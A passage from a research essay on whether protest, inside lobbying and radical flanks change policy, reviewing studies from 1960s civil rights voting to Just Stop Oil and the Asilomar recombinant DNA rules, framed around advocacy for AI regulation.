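*Do Protests Work?* combines the Tea Party and Women's March results and estimates that vote share rises by about 12 percentage points for each 1 per cent of the population that protests, so a protest by one person in a thousand would add about 1.2 points. This average is limited evidence because it draws on only two studies. Gethin and Pons also found no consistent effect of the Women's March on political attitudes. The paper's author is 90 per cent confident that protest works in some contexts, and discloses a donation to PauseAI US, which organises protests about AI.

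The Earth Day result suggests one way to reconcile these findings. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) found that people in places where it rained on the first Earth Day were less supportive of environmental protection in surveys from 1977 to 1993. But as Gethin and Pons note, the effect appeared only among people who were of school age in 1970. A poll of adults that summer might therefore have shown no effect.

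### Violent and nonviolent protest in the 1960s

If *Do Protests Work?* combines violent and nonviolent protest, the average effect is indistinguishable from zero. This is because of the political scientist Omar Wasow's study *Agenda Seeding* (2020), which found that the two had opposite effects on white voters.

Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He compared each county's votes across the 1964, 1968 and 1972 presidential elections, based on whether a protest had taken place within 100 miles in the previous two years. Some comparisons used only counties that were at least 90 per cent white, to isolate the reaction of white voters. Nearby nonviolent protest increased the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while nearby violent protest reduced it by between 2.2 and 5.4 points.

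Violence may have been more common in places that were already turning against the Democrats, so Wasow also used rainfall. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, violent protests broke out in 137 places. Rain made them less likely. Comparing counties by how much rain fell that week, Wasow estimated that the violence lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in mostly white counties that November. Rain earlier or later in the month, when there was little protest, had no detectable effect on the vote. The Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of simulations of the election without the violence.

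Wasow's explanation is that protesters' tactics influenced what newspapers wrote about. In 3,213 articles about 500 protests, he found that "march" and "civil rights" were more common in reports of nonviolent protests, while "shot" was about three times as common in reports of violent ones. When police attacked peaceful protesters, reporters still tended to write about rights. The share of Americans who thought civil rights was the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent by the middle of 1963, after the Birmingham campaign, then fell almost as quickly.

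Congress reacted to both nonviolent and violent protest. Nonviolent protest predicted more discussion of civil rights in Congress the next day, and waves of speeches about riots mostly followed waves of violence. The Civil Rights Act of 1968, which passed a week after King's death, banned discrimination in housing and included an anti-riot measure that conservatives had supported.

The evidence on violence is stronger than the evidence on nonviolence, because Wasow had no rainfall comparison for peaceful marches. The size of the backlash is also uncertain. When Wasow did not use rainfall, his estimate for April 1968 was a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. The political scientist Ryan Enos warns in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the results to the present, because racial attitudes were different in the 1960s and the riots were far more destructive. Enos, Kaufman and Sands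 (2019) found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased local support for spending on public schools. But Gethin and Pons, like Wasow, found that violence matters, since the recent protests they studied generally caused no backlash unless they became violent.

### The 3.5% rule

Activists often quote a more encouraging number from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who observed that no campaign in a historical dataset failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population actively took part at its peak. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people, or three times the turnout of the 2017 Women's March.

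Chenoweth and Maria Stephan built the dataset to compare violent and nonviolent campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or secede. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded. The 3.5 per cent figure is based on the few campaigns that became very large. Chenoweth has since acknowledged two exceptions, the 1962 uprising in Brunei and the Bahrain protests that began in 2011, which failed despite passing the threshold. Many other campaigns succeeded with far fewer people. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has also fallen to its lowest in more than a century (Chenoweth 2023, cited in Gethin and Pons).

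The rule also doesn't establish whether reaching 3.5 per cent causes success. A campaign that gets so many people to take risks in a dictatorship probably has many more sympathisers, perhaps including some soldiers and officials. It may have been close to winning before the largest crowd gathered.

There is even less reason to apply the 3.5 per cent rule to regulation in a democracy. Chenoweth counts a protest as successful if the government changes within a year of the protest's peak, according to a 2024 feature in Nature. An autocrat can fall when the army refuses to fire on a crowd, but legislators don't need the army's obedience to vote against an AI bill. An elected government can let 3.5 per cent of the population march and still win the next election with the votes of people who didn't. A campaign for a technical regulation might also succeed without a march.

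### From hearings to laws

Two studies support Amenta and colleagues' conclusion that protest has the most influence at the agenda stage. In one, *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave randomly assigned Belgian politicians to watch different versions of a television report. This makes the evidence unusually clean, because differences between the groups can't come from the politicians' earlier views. A large crowd and a united message influenced their answers most, while the protesters' respectability and commitment mattered less. The politicians' existing opinions still had a strong effect, though, and saying what you intend to do after watching a news report is much easier than voting against your party.

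Brayden King, Keith Bentele and Sarah Soule (2007) found that protest also helped issues about the rights of women, racial minorities and other groups get hearings in the US Congress. King, who co-wrote the study of suffrage bills, and his colleagues examined hearings from 1960 to the mid-1980s. Because the study compares changes over time, a court case or a scandal could have produced some of the protests and some of the hearings.

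The evidence on final decisions is weaker and sometimes contradictory. McAdam and Su (2002) compared protests against the Vietnam War with votes in Congress between 1965 and 1973. After large demonstrations, Congress voted on the war more often, but those votes were less likely to favour peace. After protests that involved violence by demonstrators, it voted on the war less often, but the votes were more likely to favour peace. Both patterns might partly reflect the course of the war.

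In *Useless Protest?*, Giugni followed the American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements from the 1970s to 1995 and found that they had little, if any, effect on policy. Any effect depended on protest coinciding with favourable public opinion and allies in government. Burstein and Linton (2002) reviewed a decade of published research on parties, interest groups and social movements, and found that these organisations influenced policy no more than about half the time. They argued that the effects would often shrink once researchers took public opinion into account, which few of the studies had done. But doing so could also understate the effect of protest, because a march that changes public opinion would get no credit for the resulting votes.

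Sato and Haselswerdt (2022) tracked gun legislation in every US state, week by week, from 2017 to 2019, a period that included the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and the marches that followed. Gun control bills were more likely to advance when there were marches for them, but the marches did not seem to discourage bills that loosened gun laws. Gethin and Pons studied the same wave of marches and found little effect on policy. The studies may disagree partly because a bill can clear a committee and still never become law. States with large marches may also have had legislators who were already willing to act after the shooting.

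Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* describes an analysis of more than 1,700 policing bills across the 50 states. Some states passed nearly 80 per cent of proposed police accountability bills, while others passed less than 2 per cent. Reform advanced where community groups kept up lobbying and public pressure between protests, and stalled where protests were occasional and had no organisation behind them. Strong groups may be more common in states that already favour reform, so the analysis can't show how much the organising contributed. Cities often failed to carry out the reforms they adopted.

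Protest therefore influences the political agenda more reliably than the final law. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* similarly found moderate evidence that protest affects public opinion, public debate and voting, but more mixed evidence that it affects policy.

Estimates of the typical effect of protest depend on which protests are studied. Social Change Lab gives typical effects of 1 to 6 percentage points on votes and 2 to 10 per cent on opinion. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites German research in which each additional protest by Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, raised the Green Party's vote share by roughly 0.5 per cent. The fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in such results. Both sets of figures come largely from movements prominent enough to attract researchers. Gethin and Pons also included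 less famous protests, and their results suggest that a typical wave of protest has close to no effect on votes and laws.

The Tea Party study suggests that an unusually successful movement gains one or two points in vote share and changes perhaps one vote a year by a member of Congress. In a two-party race, adding 1.5 points to one side's share changes the winner only if that side would otherwise have lost by less than 3 points. Effects of this size can matter a great deal in a closely divided legislature, but they will rarely get a bill passed if it is far short of a majority.

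## How far does inside access get on its own?

Studies since the 1960s have repeatedly found that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. This is odd, because a lobbyist who needs votes ought to visit the legislators whose votes are in doubt. One analysis estimated that American farm groups won votes during the debate on the 1985 farm bill by giving only $180 more in contributions, which is also odd, because almost anyone could buy votes at that price.

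*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) drew attention to these puzzles and proposed that lobbyists mostly provide free labour to legislators who already agree with them. A member of Congress cares about many issues and has a small staff, while a lobbyist specialises in a few. The lobbyist can write the analysis, count the likely votes and draft the amendment, which helps the member get more done towards a goal they already share.

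Suppose a congresswoman's staff have 100 hours to spend, and she gives 20 of them to AI. The former safety engineer writes a speech that the staff would otherwise have written, which saves them 20 hours. The congresswoman's priorities haven't changed, so she divides the saved time in the same proportions, and AI gets only 4 more hours. A colleague who gives AI 60 of her staff's 100 hours would give it 12 of the 20 saved hours. The theory therefore predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most.

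Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying is closer to a matching grant, where the amount of help depends on the office's own effort. Say the engineer offers an hour of drafting for every hour the staff put in, and the congresswoman moves ten hours from other issues to AI in response. Work on AI triples from 20 hours to 60, half from the staff and half from the engineer, while work on everything else falls from 80 hours to 70.

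The theory also explains why groups with no donations or voters to offer still get meetings, since their research is useful to a busy office. But it implies that their influence is limited. The engineer can make a sympathetic legislator far more productive, especially one who runs a committee, but her drafting won't supply the missing votes if too few legislators sympathise with the bill. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change legislators' minds, but they think the conditions for it are uncommon.

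### Getting a meeting and changing a position

Money seems to help people get meetings. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the proposed attendees had donated to campaigns, but the organisation revealed this to only a random third of the offices and described them to the rest as local constituents. The member of Congress took part 2.4 per cent of the time when the office thought the attendees were just constituents, and 12.5 per cent when it knew they were donors. The figures rise to 5.5 and 18.8 per cent if meetings with chiefs of staff are included. These percentages represent a handful of meetings, so the exact ratio is uncertain. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), 50CAN's guide for education campaigners,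 adds that being a constituent also helps and that racial discrimination can make meetings harder to get.

Kalla and Broockman measured who got access, but not what happened to policy afterwards. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) studied what happens once lobbyists have access. They ran four experiments with real lobbyists in two state legislatures, randomly choosing which legislators would receive a lobbyist's information about a bill.

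In the first, a disabled veteran who had once interned in a southern legislature briefed members in person about bills to help veterans. He met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list. They cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills he was supposed to discuss with them, compared with 16.3 per cent in the control group. After adjusting for differences between the bills, the estimated effect was −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1, so a gain of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

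When a member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information, they cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators can learn from policy information but are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist. The comparison probably overstates the staffer's effect because, by chance, his briefings covered two popular bills unusually often. Adjusting for this reduces the effect to 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be zero. But an experiment with the same staffer a year earlier found an increase of about 5 points, which makes their conclusion more plausible.

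The other three experiments are less informative. Professional lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators in a northern state and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. Hardly any did, whether or not they had received the research. All four experiments also took place late, when the content of the bills was largely settled, and under Hall and Deardorff's theory we would expect sending facts to randomly chosen legislators to have little effect. The experiments are good evidence against one idea of inside work, in which an expert persuades a legislator by explaining the problem, but they are much weaker evidence about drafting a bill with a friendly committee chair.

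Camp and colleagues also describe two experiments by other researchers. In one, a phone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbying legislators' staff worked when the lobbyist took them to dinner but not when the meeting was in the capitol building. Neither experiment showed that expertise reliably changes legislators' behaviour by itself.

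### The advantage of existing policy

Lobbying research has the same selection problem as protest research, since famous battles attract more study. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, dealt with this by sampling issues from lobbyists' work. They sampled organisations from the reports that American lobbyists must file, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the payment of social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for about four years.

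Policy changed on only 40 per cent of the issues in the book, according to Yackee's (2010) review. When policy did change, the change was more likely to be large than modest, according to another review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010). One of the best single predictors of whether a side would win was whether it was defending existing policy.

The researchers found no correlation between lobbying spending and which side won, although corporations and trade and professional associations each spent an average of $2 million a year, five times as much as citizen groups, according to the University of North Carolina's magazine Endeavors. Resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure, according to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*. Wealth may still matter, because existing policy may already contain what wealthy groups won in earlier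 decades and now only need to defend. The lobbying community also strongly reflects elite interests, according to the same summary, so some issues that matter to poorer people may never have had a lobbyist who could name them.

*Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008), an earlier paper by the same team, describes how much more work challengers do than defenders. Of the 214 sides in these disputes, 133 wanted a change. These challengers were about twice as likely as defenders to draft legislative language (48 per cent against 23). Defenders could often just watch, and 45 per cent of those who did argue made only negative arguments. A quarter of the challengers faced no active opposition, while more than a third complained that other groups or officials were ignoring them or withholding support. Some proposals therefore fail without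 active opposition, and outside pressure is most likely to help with those.

The division between insiders and officials is also less clear than the word "lobbying" suggests. About 40 per cent of the 2,221 advocates in the study worked in government. Baumgartner and colleagues found few neutral decision makers for advocates to persuade, which fits the subsidy theory well. Discouragingly for supporters of an AI reporting bill, they are the ones seeking change, while the companies need only keep things as they are.

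### When the public isn't looking

Culpepper's (2011) account of when inside work succeeds, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (quoted in Morgan and Ibsen, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*). He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which matter a great deal to company managers and hardly at all to most voters. He argues that managers got to make these rules because they had better lobbyists and because legislators deferred to them, and that campaign donations mattered less. A legislator who can't judge a technical claim, and whose voters will never hear about it, has little reason to refuse the people who seem to understand it.

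One American study fits this pattern. According to American Affairs, Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, and found that it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. But business sometimes wins on salient issues too. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, notes that Swiss companies lost national votes on immigration and executive pay but won one on an inheritance tax, which they had jointly argued would kill small firms. He also accepts that other groups can use quiet politics, as Danish trade unions have done effectively.

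The best numbers on this come from the European Union. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, asked European Commission officials about 70 proposals for laws made between 2008 and 2010. The officials identified 112 disputed issues and placed each of 1,043 lobbying groups and companies on a scale from 0 to 100 for each issue, along with the final outcome and what would have happened if the proposal had failed. A group's success is how much closer the outcome came to its position than failure of the proposal would have been:

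success = |position − result if the proposal fails| − |position − outcome|

One of the issues was how much noise car tyres could make. Manufacturers wanted no tightening of the limits, and the limits would also have stayed the same if the proposal had failed, so both positions are at 0. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit, at 100, and the outcome was 75. Environmental groups therefore score 100 − 25 = 75, and manufacturers score 0 − 75 = −75.

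By this measure 65 per cent of citizen groups won and 12 per cent lost, while 39 per cent of business groups won and 44 per cent lost. The average scores varied with the amount of conflict between interest groups and with the role of the European Parliament.

| | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All issues | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| High conflict | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Low conflict | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Parliament shares the power to make the law | −2.6 | 30.8 |
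| Other procedures, mainly consultation of Parliament | 23.6 | 14.1 |

After controlling for other factors, Dür and colleagues found no clear difference in success between business and citizen groups when conflict among lobbyists was low. This supports Culpepper's account, although such conflict isn't the same as public attention, and the number of newspaper reports about a proposal was not clearly related to success.

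Defenders of existing policy often lost here, unlike in the American results. This is probably because Baumgartner and colleagues included ideas that never got anywhere, while Dür and colleagues started with formal proposals, which the Commission tends to make only when it expects them to pass. As Dür and colleagues explain in a summary of their research, most of these proposals would tighten regulation, so a company that gets one weakened still counts as having lost. Business may also have kept other proposals from ever appearing, which would not show up in the study's data. But the study does show that citizen groups do well once an institution with the power to propose laws has taken up their cause.

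De Bruycker and Beyers studied 78 EU proposals and found that going public helped lobbyists who had coalition partners and support in the media debate. They defined success as a lobbyist achieving its policy objectives. They also found that the effect of inside or outside lobbying depended on which other tactics a group used with it, so it may be wrong to compare the two in isolation. De Bruycker (2016), in *David and Goliath in Brussels*, says that groups with unpopular positions are generally better off working behind the scenes. That summary draws on interviews with 143 lobbyists about how influential they thought they were, which is a weaker measure than whether they achieved their objectives.

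*Affluence, congruence, and lobbying success in EU climate policy* (De Bruycker and Colli, 2023) examined six EU climate issues and found that groups did better when the public agreed with them and when they had more money. So money may matter more in some fields than the American study suggests. All the European studies measure whether groups got what they wanted, not whether their lobbying caused it. Still, they give an inside advocate reason to consider whether the public agrees with her before choosing her methods, because if most people do, secrecy mainly helps her opponents.

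### Recombinant DNA

The biologists who wrote the first safety rules for genetic engineering had about as much inside access as anyone could want. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape and infect people. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines. Scientists appear to have respected the pause.

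In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could hardly survive outside the lab, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The NIH turned these principles into guidelines, which it released on 23 June 1976. A university that broke them could lose its funding.

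Going from a letter to national rules had taken less than two years, without a march or a vote in Congress. But the conditions were unusual. The experts were also the people the rules would restrict, their own funder made the decision, and no industry yet stood to lose much money.

On the day the NIH released the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. Some of the plan's strongest critics were Harvard biologists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, gladly took up their cause. The losing side in a specialist dispute had brought in a new audience, as Schattschneider described. In July the council asked for a three-month halt to such experiments, which it later extended. The city also set up a review board of residents from outside the field, including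 a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business.

The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The council made these recommendations law the following month. The outsiders mostly approved of the insiders' rules, but they also made them legally binding on everyone in the city, whether or not the NIH funded their work.

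Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. Scientists most feared Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, which would have given control to a new national commission. Scientific societies lobbied hard against it, and they had new evidence, including findings that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in September 1977, and none of the others became law.

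The pause and the Asilomar meeting came before the dispute in Cambridge and the federal bills. This order counts against the simple explanation that the threat of legislation made the scientists act responsibly. Fear of outsiders may still have played a part. On the last evening at Asilomar, lawyers warned the participants that they could be liable for accidents, and according to some accounts, this session persuaded reluctant scientists to accept strict rules.

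The case for outside pressure is stronger for the period after the guidelines took effect. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for rat insulin, used a plasmid (a loop of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) before the NIH had certified it. The team destroyed the material, but the public learned of the breach only when the journal *Science* reported it that September. Senators then questioned the scientists at a hearing. With bills pending in Congress, biologists had a reason to want their colleagues to follow the rules, because one scandal could have ended the field's right to regulate itself.

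After the bills failed, the NIH relaxed the guidelines repeatedly. By then, scientists had come to believe that the experiments were much safer than they had feared, and no known epidemic has followed from them. The NIH may have relaxed the guidelines for that reason, or because only the threat of legislation had kept them strict. Either would have led to the same relaxation at the same time, so we can't tell from this episode how much the threat mattered. It probably did more to secure compliance with the guidelines than to create them.

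The organisers of Asilomar also kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda so that the meeting could concentrate on laboratory safety. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that defining the problem as one of containment kept decisions with biologists, who were the experts on it. The narrow agenda may also be why the participants reached agreement in four days. Non-scientists gained a larger share of the seats on the NIH's advisory committee only in 1978, after the public dispute. Private companies could still choose whether to follow the guidelines, and making them compulsory nationwide would have required a law of the kind that the scientists had just helped to defeat.

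## Do radicals help or harm the moderates?

A group's reputation depends partly on what the rest of its movement does. Suppose the former safety engineer is due to meet the committee's staff about AI incident reporting. That morning, another group that wants to stop AI development altogether blocks the entrance to an AI company. The staff might find her bill reasonable by comparison and be glad to have someone calm to negotiate with. They might also assume she is connected to the blockade and cancel the meeting.

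Sociologists call both reactions radical flank effects. Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* defines these as the good or bad consequences of radical groups' actions for the reputation and effectiveness of more moderate ones. The usual explanation for a good effect is that moderates look more reasonable next to somebody extreme (contrast), and for a bad effect that people blame the whole movement for what one part of it did (contamination). Radicals can also affect moderates without changing anyone's opinion of them. They may create a crisis that officials end by making a deal with the moderates, or provoke a crackdown on everyone.

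Studies often seem to disagree because researchers use "radical" differently. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, distinguish radical tactics, radical demands, and radical rhetoric or refusal to compromise. One group can demand a ban on advanced AI using only petitions, while another smashes windows to get a modest reporting rule. Researchers also measure different outcomes. For example, the blockade could help the engineer but cost the blockaders public support and leave opinion about incident reporting unchanged.

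### Funding for civil rights groups

Systematic research on this question began with Herbert Haines's *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), which he developed into a book four years later. Haines disputed the common view that Black militants in the 1960s had set off a white backlash that hurt the rest of the movement. He reasoned that if militants had repelled outside donors, moderate groups' income from those donors should have fallen.

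For the book, Haines gathered figures from 1952 to 1970 on what individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government gave to seven organisations, ranging from the most moderate, the National Urban League, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). According to Morgan's (1990) review, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, the income of two of the more radical groups, SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. He made a similar argument about legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and both laws granted things that moderate groups had long requested.

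Morgan notes that 46 per cent of the income figures in Haines's book are estimated or missing, and that there are none for the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, although Haines treats both as part of the radical flank. The gaps are smaller for the moderate groups, whose income matters most to the argument.

It is harder to tell why the money came in. The moderates' income began to rise in 1957, before SNCC existed and nearly a decade before "Black Power" became a slogan, so something else must have caused at least the early growth. Donors might also have preferred moderates even without radicals. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that the Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s favoured established organisations working in education and law. A foundation alarmed by militants would choose such groups, but so would a cautious foundation that wasn't worried about militants.

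Chenoweth and Schock raise a different objection, that Haines measured how much money moderate groups raised and not whether they achieved their goals. Moderate groups can raise more money while their cause loses political ground. Both may have happened in the period Haines studied, since Wasow found that violent protest in those years lost the Democrats votes.

### Experiments with invented activists

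Experimenters can vary the radicals and hold everything else constant, which Haines could not do. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) asked 1,116 people, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, to read about two animal rights groups. The description of the first group had four versions. The group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals, and it either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked meat companies' offices, doused delivery trucks with blood and entrails and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held demonstrations with singing and speeches, and said how much they supported it.

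A second experiment, with 1,656 participants, used climate groups. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched and taught, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

In both experiments, people supported the moderate group slightly more if they had just read about radical tactics. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the second. In the climate experiment, people also became more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions. Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public sees a group's tactics as better evidence of what it is like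 than its demands, because a group can write its mission statement to make itself look good.

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. Radical demands reduced support for the group that made them even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, without clearly increasing support for the moderates. Neither experiment found any change in support for the wider cause, such as willingness to eat less meat or views on climate policy.

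Two of the same researchers, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, had already published a less encouraging paper with Chloe Kovacheff, *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. People who read about extreme protests identified less with the activists and supported them less. The two papers are compatible, since the 2020 paper is about support for the activists who protest and the 2022 paper is about support for a more moderate group in the same movement. But the 2020 paper suggests that extreme protests will lose a movement support, with no gain for a moderate group to offset it, if the movement has only one prominent group or if the public can't tell its groups apart.

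Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the researchers showed the moderate and extreme protests to equal numbers of people, whereas extreme protests usually get far more coverage. For example, if a million people see a march and it wins over four in every thousand, it gains 4,000 supporters. A blockade that wins over only one in a thousand gains 10,000 if ten million people see it. But the objection works only if the blockade wins over more viewers than it repels. If it loses one in a thousand on balance, more coverage means losing more supporters.

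In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) ran two similar experiments before Simpson's results came out. In the first, 485 people in the UK read a fake newspaper article about a campaign against a university that was cutting sustainable food from its catering. In one version, both groups in the campaign were peaceful. In another, the larger group was peaceful and the smaller one harassed people who ignored its petition and injured a security guard. In a third, both groups were violent, so the researchers could measure how the contrast with a peaceful group affected views of the radicals.

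Support for the peaceful group was 3.36 out of 7 when the other group was also peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent, a much larger gain than in Simpson's experiments. The violent group was about equally unpopular whether the other group was peaceful or violent.

The second experiment gave nearly the opposite result. Its 455 participants in the United States answered questions about a campaign to ban fracking in Uintah County, in which the violent group rioted and vandalised the mayor's house. Support for the peaceful group rose by only 0.27 points, which could easily be chance. Support for the violent group was 1.91 next to a peaceful group and 2.70 next to another violent one, so the contrast mainly hurt the radicals.

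The peaceful group did make a statistically significant gain among readers with strong environmental sympathies. But the difference between these readers and less sympathetic ones was not itself significant, so this is weak evidence that sympathy matters. The experiments' results may also have differed because the American article described the two groups as former colleagues who had split over tactics. Readers may find it harder to see a contrast between groups with a shared past. The experiments also differed in country, cause and type of violence, any of which could explain the different results.

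Dasch and colleagues report both effects in both experiments once they control for how people rated the other group. This adjustment is hard to interpret because the article itself changed those ratings.

A small replication casts doubt on the large British result. In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) gave the peaceful and mixed versions of the catering story to 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the peaceful group. The table compares all five experiments. Its last column divides each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers varied, so that results on different scales can be compared.

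| Experiment | People compared | Gain in support for the moderate group | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.24 on a 7-point scale | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 3.8 on a 100-point scale | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, UK catering | 319 | 0.76 on a 7-point scale | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, US fracking | 305 | 0.27 on a 7-point scale | 0.16 |
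| Kane, US catering | 127 | Close to zero | 0.03 |

A gain of 0.14 means that a random person who has read about radicals will support the moderates more than a random person who hasn't about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For a gain of 0.50, the figure is 64 per cent. Kane's sample was too small to detect an effect of 0.14, but the results make an effect as large as 0.50 unlikely, at least for Americans. Kane's participants were also less conservative than the British ones and included fewer women. Together, the experiments suggest that contrast is real but small.

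The effect may be even smaller outside an experiment. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that reading about two groups in quick succession makes people more likely to contrast them, and that nobody in their experiments was trying to link the moderates to the radicals. Political opponents have good reason to make that link. All five experiments also compared a radical group with a second moderate group, so they measured the effect of one group in a movement becoming more extreme, not the effect of a radical group joining a movement that had none.

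### The motorway blockade

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) analysed nationally representative surveys of 1,415 people, taken before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more conventional environmental group, rose from about 50 to about 53 per cent within two weeks. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth.

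The survey is more realistic than an experiment with a fake article, since people learned about the blockade from hostile newspapers and angry drivers, but it provides weaker evidence of cause. The annual United Nations climate conference was taking place in Egypt at the same time, and it might have improved people's opinion of environmental groups by itself. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both the conference and the blockade. The survey also can't show whether the gain lasted until Christmas.

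Other field studies have found contamination. According to Dasch and colleagues, Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) found that an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement, and Farrer and Klein (2022) found that Green candidates in the United States received fewer votes where environmental sabotage had taken place nearby. The Barcelona result concerns support for the movement as a whole, which is similar to what Feinberg's experiments measured. The American result is harder to reconcile with the motorway survey, because a Green candidate is a moderate who had no part in the sabotage. However, people can say they support Friends of the Earth without giving anything up, whereas voting Green means not voting for another candidate. Sabotage is also more extreme than sitting above a motorway.

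### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

Chenoweth and Schock tested the argument that peaceful movements win only because a more threatening group is also active. They studied 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, from the dataset behind the 3.5 per cent rule. In 48 of the campaigns, an armed group was active in the country at the same time, either inside the movement or separate from it. Of those 48, 46 per cent fully succeeded, compared with 60 per cent of the 58 campaigns without an armed group.

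With so few campaigns, the difference could be chance. The figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 33 percentage points to a gain of about 4, so they are much better evidence against a large benefit than against a large harm. Campaigns did worst when the armed group came from within the movement, succeeding in 12 of 29 cases, but this gap was not significant after controlling for other differences, such as how democratic the country was.

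Armed groups may harm a campaign by keeping people at home. Allowing for population, campaigns with an armed group attracted about 50,000 people at their peak, while those without one attracted about 100,000, and larger campaigns were more likely to win. But low turnout may also lead to armed groups, since activists who can't attract a crowd may turn to weapons. Chenoweth and Schock therefore examined four campaigns in which low turnout could not have produced the armed group. They found mainly harmful effects in Burma in 1988 and in South Africa between 1952 and 1961. They found both helpful and harmful effects in the Philippines between 1983 and 1986 and in South Africa between 1983 and 1994. An average effect near zero may therefore combine benefits in some campaigns with damage in others.

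All of these campaigns were trying to change who ruled a country, and the armed groups killed people, so we can learn little from them about the effects of a sit-in at a company's office. But they give no support to the idea that violence helps moderates by making them look reasonable by comparison.

### From approval to policy

A rise in approval for Friends of the Earth can change a law only if a legislator notices it, cares about it and connects it to a bill, and each step would weaken an effect that was small to begin with. Officials could also respond to radicals directly, whatever the public thinks, so studies that measured government decisions are useful too.

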